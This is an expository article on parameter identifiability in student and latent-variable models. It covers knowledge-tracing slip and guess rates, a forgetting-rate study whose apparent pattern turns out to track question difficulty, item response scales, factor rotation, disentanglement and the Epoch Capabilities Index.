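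They also give a fitting algorithm that respects these limits. Their new condition implies van de Sande's bound, because any floor below L₀ is also below 1, and it also constrains L₀. They nonetheless describe their conditions as less strict than those from earlier fixed-point analysis.

Of Beck and Chang's three parameter settings, only Guess satisfies the constraints of Shchepakin and colleagues. Knowledge fails because its guess rate is zero and the constraints require a higher one, and Reading Tutor fails because its L₀ of 0.01 is below the minimum of 0.11. However, the constraints do little to narrow the choice among settings that produce the same class curve, since they allow every guess rate in that range from just above 0 to 0.48.

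The requirement on L₀ is also hard to defend for a new topic. If hardly anyone knows a skill at the start and a tenth of pupils learn it from each question, the estimate should rise after a first wrong answer, because the pupil has just had a chance to learn. Doroudi and Brunskill's fast all-at-once learners start with no knowledge and learn at a rate of 0.3. For their true parameters, the constraint sets a floor of 0.40 on L₀, so it would exclude the true value of 0. An estimate that starts at L₀ = 0 rises to T after one question under Shchepakin and colleagues' own learning equation, but they set this case aside on the grounds that the estimate would stay at zero forever.

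Hawkins, Heffernan and Baker (2014), in *Learning Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Parameters with a Knowledge Heuristic and Empirical Probabilities*, estimate when each pupil learned the skill and then count answers, instead of searching over parameters. For a pupil who answers wrong, right, wrong, right, right, they try all six possible learning points, from already knowing the skill to never learning it, and keep the one that agrees with the most answers. Learning just before the second question and just before the fourth both agree with four of the five answers, so they average the two. The guess rate is then the share of correct answers given before learning, and the slip rate is the share of wrong answers given after it.

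They tested this method on 1,579 students who had worked on 61,522 problems in ASSISTments, an online tutor. Its average error was 0.374, against 0.383 for expectation-maximisation, the usual search method. It did slightly worse on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, at 0.428 against 0.424. It ran faster, and its guess and slip rates cannot exceed 0.5.

That last guarantee comes from the counting rule and has little to do with the pupils. If more than half of a pupil's answers after the supposed learning point were wrong, "never learned it" would fit the answers better, and the method would assign that label instead. The rule can also miss real slips. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that it always treats a wrong first answer as a sign of not knowing. A pupil who knew the skill, slipped on the first question and then got nine right will be counted as having learned it on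 that first question, which lowers L₀ and raises T. The researchers didn't check their parameters against any outside measure of knowledge.

StanBKT, a software package by Pradhan and colleagues, returns a full posterior distribution for each parameter, which is a range of values weighted by how plausible they are given the data and the prior. A single best estimate can hide a wide range of settings that fit almost equally well, whereas a posterior will show them as a wide spread, with high guess rates paired with low initial knowledge. Pradhan and colleagues doubt that priors alone will prevent degenerate fits, so they also cap guess and slip at 0.5. The posterior still depends on BKT's equations being right. With enough gradual learners, it would narrow around a slip rate somewhere above 0.4, and the small error bar would make a misnamed quantity look well established.

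### Where a prior decides the answer

One objection to bounds and priors is that they select an answer the data don't support. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, worked out what a prior does in a non-identified model, using a problem much like BKT. Researchers give people two imperfect tests for an exposure, such as a tuberculosis infection, without knowing either test's error rates or how common the exposure is. The table of test results supplies only three numbers for estimating these five unknowns. In BKT's terms, exposure corresponds to knowing the skill, a false negative to a slip, and a false positive to a lucky guess.

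Gustafson's method is to split the posterior average into a part that the data inform and a part that they don't. For the guess rate in a BKT model fitted only to class averages, the split looks like this:

E[G | data] = E[ E[G | A, S, T] | data ]

The data determine A, S and T, the three numbers that define the class curve. The inner average over all guess rates compatible with those numbers depends only on the prior. If an analyst treats every combination of initial knowledge and guessing as equally likely, the average guess rate for Beck and Chang's curve will approach 0.30 as the data accumulate. If the analyst also applies the Cognitive Tutors' cap of 0.30, it will approach 0.16. Adding more pupils to the class average would not change either limit, so the complaint is correct here.

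It fails for the bound G + S < 1 in versions of BKT that allow forgetting, which StanBKT supports. The labels "knows" and "doesn't know" are then interchangeable. If you replace L₀ with 1 − L₀, swap the learning and forgetting rates, and replace G with 1 − S and S with 1 − G, every sequence of answers keeps the same probability. Liu, Culpepper and Chen (2023), in *Psychometrika*, cite general conditions under which hidden Markov models are identifiable only up to this kind of relabelling. Each setting with G + S above 1 therefore has an equivalent below 1 that fits equally well, and the bound only selects the version whose labels make sense. Gustafson imposes the matching restriction in his work on medical tests and calls it very mild because researchers can usually rule out a test that does worse than chance.

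Standard BKT has no such twin, because relabelling would turn learning into forgetting, which the model doesn't allow, so the bound can make the fit worse. An estimate at the bound is a sign that the best fit lies beyond it, and developers should check the model before they trust the estimate.

Some models fall between these cases because they are identifiable in theory, but only barely. Gustafson makes his example identifiable by dividing people into two groups with different rates of exposure. With 2,000 people and rates of 25% and 35%, the estimate of the overall rate, which is actually 30%, is still typically off by about 12 percentage points. This is roughly double the error when the rates are 20% and 40%. When the groups are that similar, the prior can influence the estimate considerably even in large samples. BKT has the same problem when G + S is close to 1, because each answer then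 gives very little information about the student's knowledge.

Priors can't correct the slip rate fitted to the gradual learners, because the answer sequences determine it. A prior centred on 0.05 would lose its influence as records accumulated. A hard cap at 0.1 would limit the slip rate, but the other parameters would have to change to compensate.

Being able to read the formula does help developers. Anyone who sees S = 0.448 can work out that "knows the skill" means answering 55% of questions correctly, and can decide not to call that mastery. This check works only when the number looks odd. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students with a forgetting rate of 0.01 and a slip rate of 0.05, then fitted the same model and got estimates of 0.022 and 0.036. A teacher would have found either estimate believable, but both are more than two posterior standard deviations from the truth. A small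 part of the error in forgetting arises because the simulation deletes a fifth of the answers and the software treats the rest as consecutive, but that would raise the estimate only from 0.01 to about 0.0125.

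## A forgetting rate that tracked question difficulty

Across 39 school topics, the forgetting rate in Kostanian and Beklaryan's model was higher where the questions were harder, but when they tested this pattern, they concluded that it had little to do with forgetting. The rate had looked plausible, unlike a fitted slip rate of 0.448, and researchers in this field often offer such patterns as evidence that a parameter measures what it is named after. Kostanian and Beklaryan had proved the model's parameters identifiable under a suitable practice schedule, yet the forgetting rate was still hard to interpret.

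### The equation for mastery

Where BKT has only two states, this model gives each learner a level of mastery, k, between 0 and 1 for every concept, and the level changes continuously. For concept i,

dk_i/dt = u_i(1 − k_i) − Λ_i k_i

The left side is the rate at which mastery changes. The first term on the right is learning, where u_i is the push from practice and the factor (1 − k_i) shrinks the gain as mastery approaches 1. The second term is forgetting, where the rate Λ_i is the fraction of current mastery lost per unit of time. When a learner stops practising, u_i = 0 and mastery decays exponentially towards zero.

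Practice on any concept can contribute to the push:

u_i = Σ_j A_ij(1 − e^(−α_j p_j))

Here p_j is how intensely the learner is practising concept j. The practice response, α_j, controls how soon extra practice stops helping. The transfer, A_ij, is how much practice on concept j helps with concept i, and A_ii is the direct effect of practising concept i itself. (The full equation also has a random term, which Kostanian and Beklaryan set to zero.)

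Mastery, k, is a latent variable, so the model must also relate it to students' answers. It does this by passing β(k − ½) − δ through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, to get the chance of a correct answer. The slope β sets how sharply accuracy rises with mastery, and δ is the difficulty of the questions. In the main study, each topic has its own β and δ.

### A schedule that determines every parameter

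The theorem covers two concepts, say fractions and ratios, and assumes that researchers can observe mastery continuously and without error. The eight unknowns are four transfers, two practice responses and two forgetting rates. The schedule must include a rest period, a period in which the learner practises only fractions at varying intensity, and a similar period for ratios.

During rest, the learning term is zero, so mastery changes only through forgetting. If mastery of fractions falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in ten days, the forgetting rate is ln(0.8/0.4)/10 = ln 2/10, or about 0.069 per day.

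The learner then practises fractions alone. With the forgetting rate in hand, the researchers can rearrange the first equation to calculate the push:

u = (dk/dt + Λk) / (1 − k)

Suppose the push is 0.2 at a practice intensity of 1. As in the a·b problem, this value alone can't separate transfer from practice response. A transfer of 0.4 with a response of 0.69 gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a transfer of 0.25 with a response of 1.61 gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Doubling the intensity would distinguish the two pairs, because the first predicts a push of 0.30 and the second predicts 0.24.

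Doubling the intensity multiplies the push by 1 + e^(−αp). Each ratio between 1 and 2 corresponds to exactly one value of αp, so the measured ratio determines α, and α then determines the transfer. Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that this works for any two different intensities.

While the learner practises only fractions, mastery of ratios changes only through transfer and forgetting, so the transfer from fractions to ratios can be calculated from that change. Repeating the steps with the concepts swapped gives the remaining values. Without noise, seven well-placed measurements are enough, and on simulated data the formulas returned the true values to within rounding error.

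In *Input-Dependent Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Systems*, Villaverde, Evans and colleagues (2018) found a similar need for variation in a two-compartment model of the body. A steadily rising input can determine the model's parameters, but a constant input can't.

The closed-form calculation is very sensitive to noise. When Kostanian and Beklaryan added errors of 0.01 to the mastery values, the reconstructed parameters were off by 18%. Errors of 0.02 put them off by 75%, and errors of 0.05 by 3,400%. Real tutors record only right and wrong answers, so mastery has to be estimated from those. Even if mastery were just the chance of answering correctly, measuring a level of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.01 would take 1,600 questions, and the learner's mastery would change while answering them.

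The rest period also gives a true forgetting rate only if forgetting is exponential. Psychologists have run experiments on forgetting since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus described his results with a power function and later a logarithmic one. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated his experiment with one person, who learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after gaps of between 20 minutes and 31 days. In four experiments with sentences, *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* found that most forgetting happened within a day and that it slowed afterwards.

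If forgetting slows over time, the fitted rate depends on the length of the break. Suppose mastery falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after ten days but only to 0.33 after twenty. The rate is 0.069 per day when fitted to the first ten days and 0.044 when fitted to all twenty. A third test in the middle of the break would reveal the problem. The cause is semantic degeneracy rather than too little data.

### What ordinary logs leave out

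Learners who choose their own practice rarely follow such a schedule. If someone practises steadily, mastery settles where learning and forgetting balance. Setting dk/dt to zero gives

k* = u / (u + Λ)

A learner with a push u of 0.4 and a forgetting rate Λ of 0.1 settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. So does one with a push of 0.8 and a forgetting rate of 0.2. Once settled, the two learners answer with equal accuracy, no matter how many answers a tutor records, because the steady level depends only on the ratio of u to Λ.

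The two learners need different teaching. If the rates are per day and both learners stop practicing for five days, the first falls to 0.49 and the second to 0.29. A tutor that mistook the second learner for the first would schedule the second learner's review too late.

The difficulty parameter δ adds another ambiguity, because nobody observes k* directly. With a slope of 1.4, close to the values fitted in the main study, a learner with a k* of 0.8 answers 60% of questions correctly when δ is 0. A learner with a k* of 0.6 also scores 60% if the questions are easier, with δ at −0.28. With a push of 0.4, these two learners have forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.27. Kostanian and Beklaryan report from a companion analysis that in this situation, the search's starting point and any penalty terms determine how much the fit attributes to forgetting and how much to difficulty.

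Short breaks between answers do little to help estimate the forgetting rate. A learner who forgets at 0.069 per day will drop from 0.8 to about 0.798 in an hour, a change far too small to see in a handful of answers. In the logs that Kostanian and Beklaryan used, 96.9% of the gaps between answers were shorter than an hour.

Tutoring software's choice of questions can also make its data hard to interpret. In *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek consider a course in which everyone gets the same questions in the same order. If skill and difficulty both rise by 0.5 per question, the pattern of right and wrong answers is the same as if nobody learned and every question were equally hard. Varying the order between learners would help separate skill from difficulty.

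They also simulated pupils who learned exactly as BKT assumes, with a slip rate of 0.12 and initial knowledge of 0.25. When every pupil answered 20 questions, the fit gave 0.10 and 0.27. When pupils stopped after three correct answers in a row, it gave 0.52 and 0.72. The short records or the search are likely causes. The failure isn't structural, because every pupil still gives at least three answers, and a stopping rule based only on recorded answers shouldn't bias a maximum-likelihood fit given unlimited data. A researcher who read the second set of values as facts about the pupils would think most had arrived knowing the skill.

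### A correlation of 0.83

For their main test, Kostanian and Beklaryan used records from 25,000 learners on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese online learning site whose exercises were grouped into 39 topics. They fitted the model five times with different random seeds and compared each topic's forgetting rate with its difficulty. The average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means the two rank the topics identically. It was still 0.78 after allowing for the number of answers recorded on each topic.

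*MemoryKT* (2025), which describes a neural model of student memory, offers similar evidence. It plots one of the model's internal quantities for 100 students against a calculated "forgetting score" and against their share of correct answers. It treats the positive correlations as support for its account of memory.

The setup of the Junyi study gives some reason to doubt that the link between Λ and difficulty reflects forgetting. Kostanian and Beklaryan calculated difficulty as the share of wrong answers in the same logs they used to fit the model, though at one point they call it "independently measured". A higher Λ lowers the steady level of mastery and therefore the predicted share of correct answers, so raising it can improve the fit on hard topics even if students don't forget them faster. Raising δ could do the same, and both parameters did rise with difficulty.

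The main runs also measured time in questions answered, so a one-minute pause and a month's absence each counted as one step. The fitted rates ran from 0.031 to 0.085 per step. At those rates, without practice or transfer, a learner would lose half their mastery of a topic over 8 to 22 questions on other topics, which some learners would answer in one sitting.

In the first of four controls, Kostanian and Beklaryan shuffled each learner's answers into a random order. This kept the number of right and wrong answers on every topic but removed any information about what a learner did before or after a gap. The correlation between forgetting rate and question difficulty fell only slightly, from 0.845 in the original run to 0.829.

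They then fitted BKT to the same data. Standard BKT has no forgetting parameter, yet its slip rates correlated with difficulty at 0.795 and its guess rates at −0.699. The slip rate, which is named after careless mistakes, therefore tracked difficulty almost as well as the forgetting rate did. Fitting either model means matching how often learners get each topic wrong, so differences in difficulty show up in whichever parameters the model has.

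The other two controls used a better comparison than difficulty. For each topic, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured how steeply accuracy falls as the time since the last practice grows. They refitted the model with real elapsed time, and the new forgetting rates correlated with these slopes at 0.49. When they took the timestamps out again, the correlation was 0.504, so the agreement can't come from anything the model learned about elapsed time. One possible explanation is that accuracy also falls faster on hard topics, so anything related to difficulty would correlate somewhat with the slopes.

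Adjusted for topic, the learners' accuracy did fall, from 75.1% after gaps of less than an hour to 58.9% after gaps of more than thirty days. However, learners who stay away for a month may differ in other ways from those who don't. Only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so predicting those answers correctly does little to improve a fit that weights every answer equally.

Kostanian and Beklaryan also replaced the 39 forgetting rates with a single rate for all topics. Both versions predicted new learners' answers with an AUC of 0.6553. The difficulty parameter δ already captured topic difficulty, correlating with it at 0.945 in both versions. Topics may still differ in how fast people forget them, but these predictions give no evidence that they do.

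Restarting the search would not have exposed the problem, because the five runs ordered the topics almost identically. The forgetting rates from any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.995. Runs can agree because they start from similar values and follow similar paths, so agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the rates measure forgetting.

### Replaying the schedule with known rates

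In the most informative test, Kostanian and Beklaryan replaced the real answers with answers simulated from the model, using forgetting rates they chose themselves. They kept the real schedule, so every simulated learner met the same topics in the same order as a real one. They also kept the transfers, practice responses and slopes from the original fit, and adjusted δ until each topic's error rate matched the real one to within 0.001. They then fitted the model again to the simulated answers.

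| Answers | True forgetting rates | Correlation of fitted rates with difficulty | Lowest and highest fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.05 for every topic | 0.72 | 0.030, 0.085 |
| Simulated | Different, but unrelated to difficulty | 0.69 | 0.029, 0.085 |
| Real | Unknown | 0.83 | 0.031, 0.085 |

In the first simulation, all topics had the same forgetting rate, but the fitted rates for some topics were still almost three times as high as for others. These differences tracked question difficulty nearly as closely as in the real data. In the second simulation, the fitted rates correlated with the true ones at only 0.18. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation was 0.25, and in three of the five runs the margin of error included zero.

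A gap remains between 0.72 and 0.83, and Kostanian and Beklaryan say they can't explain it. Real differences in forgetting might account for some of it, as might any mismatch between real learners and the model. The replay also takes most of its settings from the fit being questioned, so it shows what would happen if those settings were roughly right.

Software that used the fitted forgetting rates to schedule reviews would bring hard topics back sooner, which may be reasonable because learners get those topics wrong more often. But a teacher who was told that the class "forgets" ratios faster than fractions might schedule more frequent revision even if the class had never understood ratios.

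### How far the controls reach

Kostanian and Beklaryan checked whether their control would accept a real forgetting rate, since a control that rejects everything is useless. They simulated 5,000 learners on 39 topics, using a planned schedule of isolated practice at two intensities and rests of at least 20 steps with tests at the start, middle and end. The true forgetting rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 per step.

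Their first attempt failed even with this schedule. The fitted rates correlated with the true ones at about 0.1, both before and after shuffling. To find out why, they compared two models that needed no fitting, one with the true forgetting rates and one with the same rates assigned to the wrong topics. The AUCs differed by only 0.0005. With those settings, the answers contained almost no information about forgetting for shuffling to remove, so the control was uninformative.

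They then searched for settings where this difference was larger, without looking at any fitted values. Weaker effects of practice and a steeper link between mastery and answers raised it to 0.018. The fitted and true rates now correlated at 0.40 after allowing for difficulty, and shuffling reduced this to 0.03. The control worked, but the recovered values were still poor. True rates that differed by a factor of twenty produced fitted rates between 0.044 and 0.073, so a topic with a half-life of 69 steps and one with a half-life of 3.5 steps would both appear to have a half-life of roughly 9 to 16 steps.

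*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, recommends simulating with parameter values in the range estimated from the real data, because a model may recover its parameters in one range and fail in another. The replay does this, but the successful positive control had slopes between 2 and 3.5, outside the range for Junyi, where they were about 1.4.

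The positive control also limits what the shuffle can establish about Junyi. In the simulation where the fitted rates did contain some information about forgetting, their correlation with difficulty was 0.98 before shuffling and 0.99 after it. A difficulty correlation that survives shuffling is therefore not evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't prove that the rates contain no information about forgetting. Shuffling did change the correlation with the true rates, but those are unknown for real learners. The replay and the removal of the timestamps are stronger evidence against the Junyi rates.

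The proof applies to only two concepts, while the Junyi model has 39. In a simulation with five concepts and a suitable schedule, the model recovered which concepts help with which, but Kostanian and Beklaryan don't prove the general case. The proof also assumes continuous, noise-free observation of mastery, so it doesn't imply that sparse right-and-wrong answers must fail. They describe the link between the theorem and the Junyi result as an analogy. They tested the forgetting rates on only one real dataset, with one split into training and test learners. On three other datasets their model predicted answers less accurately than a neural network, and on two of them less accurately than BKT, so a better model might extract more about forgetting from the same logs.

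### Testing a parameter's name

Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend at least a shuffle and a simple baseline for anyone who claims a parameter is interpretable. Both are easy to run, and they would have stopped the 0.83 from being published as a discovery about memory. Their own results suggest that researchers should also add the replay, which needs only the existing schedule and a computer, because it directly tests whether the procedure would have reported the same pattern if the pattern weren't there.

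Another test is to remove the named mechanism. *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (Kadir, 2026) does this for a variant of BKT with a "fractional memory" term, which lets changes in mastery several questions ago affect the current estimate. The term should matter most after a long break. Kadir trained the model with and without it on 676,848 answers, keeping everything else the same. On answers that came at least 14 days after the previous one, the AUC was 0.567 with the term and 0.576 without it, and the version without it scored higher in all five runs. Kadir writes that "a named parameter is not an interpretation". This is a stronger negative result than the tie on Junyi, because the mechanism made predictions worse in the cases it was meant for.

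A parameter can pass all of these tests on one task and still not describe a person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning games in a single session and fitted a well-tested model to each game. Two of the models had a parameter called "forgetting". It averaged 0.056 in one game and 0.19 in the other, and the researchers found no evidence that it carried over between them. Poor fitting is an unlikely explanation, because they chose the models carefully and checked that each could reproduce people's behaviour. A forgetting rate from one game may fairly summarise behaviour in that game, but it would have to be tested on a second task to support a claim about someone's memory.

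Limiting a model to a few well-justified parameters leaves less room for different parameter values to fit equally well, but it doesn't rule this out. The steady level u/(u + Λ) has only two parameters, both with a sensible justification, and steady practice still can't separate them. In *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, Schill (2026) argues for models with few parameters, each justified from outside the data, because flashcard software logs contain only the review intervals that earlier scheduling programs chose. A test set from the same logs can't show which model will hold up at other intervals. Schill's proposed model has 7 fitted weights, against 34 in the leading alternative, and predicts almost as well.

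Schill notes that flashcard research lacks live trials comparing the best schedulers. Kostanian and Beklaryan also leave their planned course for future work. That course would need real breaks from practice, blocks of practice on one concept at intensities that differ by at least a factor of two, and tests when learners are near neither zero nor full mastery. A school holiday could serve as the break, with a short test before and after, as long as the pupils didn't practise in between.

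## Ability scores and factors without a fixed scale

A forgetting rate is measured as a fraction lost per unit of time, but many latent variables have no natural unit. Mathematical ability has no natural zero either, so test-makers have to choose both. An ambiguity like this is harmless when every equally good parameter setting gives the same answer to the question you care about. Choosing a zero and a unit is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but latent-variable models can leave much more than the scale undetermined.

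### No zero and no unit

Exam boards use item response models to compare people who answered different questions. BKT puts a pupil in one of two states, but these models give each person an ability, θ, that can be any number. In the two-parameter version each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

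P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With an ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the chance of a correct answer is σ(1 × (2 − 1)), or 73%. Doubling every ability and difficulty, then adding 10 to each, and halving every discrimination changes these values to 14, 12 and 0.5. The chance is still 73%, because 0.5 × (14 − 12) is also 1. Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, describe this shift and stretch as the well-known ambiguity of the two-parameter model.

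Three pupils with abilities of 1, 2 and 4 on the first scale have abilities of 12, 14 and 18 on the second. The second pupil is twice as able as the first on one scale and 17% more able on the other, so neither ratio is meaningful. But the gap between the second and third pupils is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales. Changing the scale preserves rankings, ratios of gaps and every predicted answer.

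### Swapped labels

A mixture model divides people into hidden groups. Suppose 30% of pupils answer 90% of questions correctly and the rest answer 40% correctly. We can swap the groups' names without changing the model's predictions, as with the two states of BKT with forgetting. With r groups there are r! ways to assign the names, which is 2 for two groups and 120 for five.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes, in *Identifiability of latent class models with many observed variables*, consider a model good enough for most practical purposes if this renaming is its only ambiguity. They warn that the renaming can still cause major problems in Bayesian work. If the software averages over both namings, it estimates that each group in the example makes up 50% of the class and has an accuracy of 65%, although neither group has that accuracy.

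Counting parameters won't show whether renaming the hidden groups is the only problem. Allman and colleagues cite a model by Leo Goodman with three hidden groups and four yes-or-no questions. The 16 possible answer patterns have 15 independent frequencies, more than the model's 14 parameters, but the distributions it can produce vary in only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit equally well.

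Renaming can also fail in a way that reverses a causal conclusion. In *Parameter Identifiability of Discrete Bayesian Networks with Hidden Variables*, Allman, Rhodes and colleagues studied small networks of two-valued variables, with arrows showing which variables each one depends on. In one network, a hidden variable influences four observed ones, and one of those four influences the other three. They found that four parameter settings for this network give the same data, while renaming alone would account for two.

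Their numerical example is abstract, but it could describe 100 pupils of two hidden types, some of whom received coaching before taking three tests. Type affects who gets coached as well as who passes. The three results are enough to separate the two types among the coached pupils, and again among the uncoached. On the first test, the groups look like this:

| | One type | The other type |
|---|---|---|
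| Not coached | 16 pupils, 60% pass | 56 pupils, 20% pass |
| Coached | 24 pupils, 40% pass | 4 pupils, 10% pass |

The data don't show which coached and uncoached groups are the same type. If the table has them in the right columns, coaching lowers the pass rate of one type from 60% to 40% and of the other from 20% to 10%. Coaching all 100 pupils would produce 22 passes, compared with 36 if nobody were coached. If the two coached groups should be swapped, coaching lowers the pass rate of one type from 60% to 10% but raises that of the other from 20% to 40%. The second type would then make up 80 of the 100 pupils, so coaching everyone would produce 34 passes, compared with 28 if nobody were coached.

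Swapping the names of the types in both rows changes neither total, because each total adds up both types. Swapping them in only one row changes the sign of the effect. A school couldn't tell from these records whether coaching helps, however many pupils they covered, but it could find out by assigning coaching at random.

### Rotated factors

Models with several abilities have a further ambiguity. In the usual formula, given in *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), each question has a "loading" on every ability. The model multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the products, subtracts the question's difficulty and passes the result through σ.

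Take an AI model with a coding ability of 3 and a vision ability of 1, and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees. The AI model's abilities become 2.83 and −1.41, and the loadings change to match:

| Benchmark | Original loadings | Rotated loadings | Total before subtracting difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 3 |
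| Describing photographs | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| Writing code to copy a chart | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 4 |

Both sets of loadings give the same totals, and this holds for any AI model and any angle of rotation. A reader would interpret the original factors as two separate skills, coding and vision. After the rotation, the first factor helps with everything, so the reader would call it "general capability", and the second looks like a leaning towards vision at the expense of coding. If the two abilities are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the rotated pair is too, so we can't use the distribution of abilities across AI models to choose between the two versions either.

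This ambiguity changes the explanation, so a developer can't tell from the loadings what to train. Raising "coding ability" by one unit would improve two of the three benchmarks, while raising "general capability" would improve all three. Researchers often fix the rotation by assuming that a particular test doesn't depend on a particular factor. In a two-factor model, some rotation always makes one chosen loading zero, so the data can contradict such assumptions only when researchers make more than one.

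A real analysis of AI benchmarks produced two factors much like the rotated pair. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. His method, principal components analysis, picks the direction with the most variation first. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't show that AI models have one general ability and one quirk rather than two or three specific skills.

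### Guessing floors and ceilings

Candidates can guess, so many item response models add a floor, c, below which the chance of a correct answer never falls. Some also lower the ceiling to allow for slips, by an amount d:

P = c + (1 − c − d)·σ(a(θ − b))

Noventa and colleagues collect decades of complaints about estimating these parameters, including a warning from 1982 that the guessing parameters can "wreak havoc" with the difficulties. An easy question shows why. Suppose every candidate has an ability between 0 and 2. A question with a floor of 0.25, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −1 gives almost the same curve as one with no floor, a discrimination of 0.96 and a difficulty of −1.43:

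| Ability | Floor of 0.25 | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| −4 | 29% | 8% |

Finding out whether people guess would require candidates far weaker than those who took the test. This is a practical problem that testing a wider range of people would fix. It becomes structural if nobody knows the shape of the rest of the curve. Any curve with a floor of 0.25 can also be described as a curve with a floor of 0 and a different shape above it, so the estimated guess rate depends on assuming that the rest of the curve follows σ. Noventa and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of ambiguity, in which two different models, rather than two settings of one model, produce the same data.

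### When the decoder can bend

In the models discussed so far, a simple, fixed formula connects the factors to the data. Modern generative models replace the formula with a decoder, a neural network that turns a few hidden factors into data such as an image. Suppose a decoder draws a disc from two independent numbers, the disc's size and its brightness. Many researchers hoped that a network trained only on such images would recover the two numbers, a goal they call disentanglement.

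Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the independent factors in a linear decoder can be recovered up to their order and scale if at most one of them is normally distributed. Rotation is a problem mainly for normal factors, because only their joint distribution stays the same under every rotation.

A flexible decoder removes that protection. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that, for any set z of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z. Each of these functions also makes every component of f(z) depend on every component of z almost everywhere. If a decoder g produces images from z, the decoder g(f⁻¹(·)) produces the same images, equally often, from f(z).

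The proof transforms each factor so that it follows a normal distribution, rotates the factors together, and then reverses the transformation. For example, if size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a disc with a size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5 has values of 1.28 and 0 on the normal scale. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Each new number is a blend of size and brightness, but the new numbers are also independent and evenly spread, and a suitably altered decoder produces the same disc from them, so no number of images could show which pair is the real one.

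Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. How well the factors separated depended more on the random seed and the training settings than on the choice of method. A tidy "size" factor in one run may therefore be due to luck, and a researcher couldn't have picked out that run without already knowing the true factors.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) restores identification by assuming that researchers also observe something that changes how the factors are distributed, such as a class label or the time. The factors must be independent within each class. If they are normal, with means and variances that differ enough between classes, identifying two factors requires five classes. With a smooth one-to-one decoder, the factors are then recoverable up to their order and a separate, possibly uneven, rescaling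 of each. A person would still have to look at the images to decide which factor to call "size".

*Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information* (Kivva et al., 2022) shows that the factors can be recovered without labels, up to a linear transformation, if they come from a mixture of normal distributions and the decoder is piecewise linear. This rules out nonlinear distortions of the factors but not rotations.

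### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single ability scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years and can't be used to compare models over longer periods. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it, which treats each benchmark like one question in an item response model:

score = σ(α(C − D))

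Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Because the scale can be shifted and stretched, they had to fix two numbers, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

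The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index. GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 on the paper's scale and 19% higher on the public index. Epoch AI tells readers that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves" and that only comparisons between scores are meaningful.

Which comparisons are meaningful depends on how much of the scale is arbitrary. Choosing new anchor values can only shift the scale and stretch it evenly. Someone who doubts the assumed S-shaped curve could also stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

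| Claim | Holds with other anchor values | Holds if the scale stretches unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4 | No | No |
| The best models gain 15 points a year | No | No |
| Progress sped up by a factor of 1.85 | Yes | No |
| A gain from 100 to 110 equals one from 140 to 150 | Yes | No |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Choosing other anchors for the scale would change both rates but not their ratio, while stretching the scale unevenly would change the ratio too. For example, the best models scored about 127 in April 2024. If the scale stays the same below 127 and each point above it shrinks to 0.54 of a point, the best models improve at about 8 points a year throughout. Every predicted benchmark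 score stays the same if each benchmark's curve bends at 127 to compensate.

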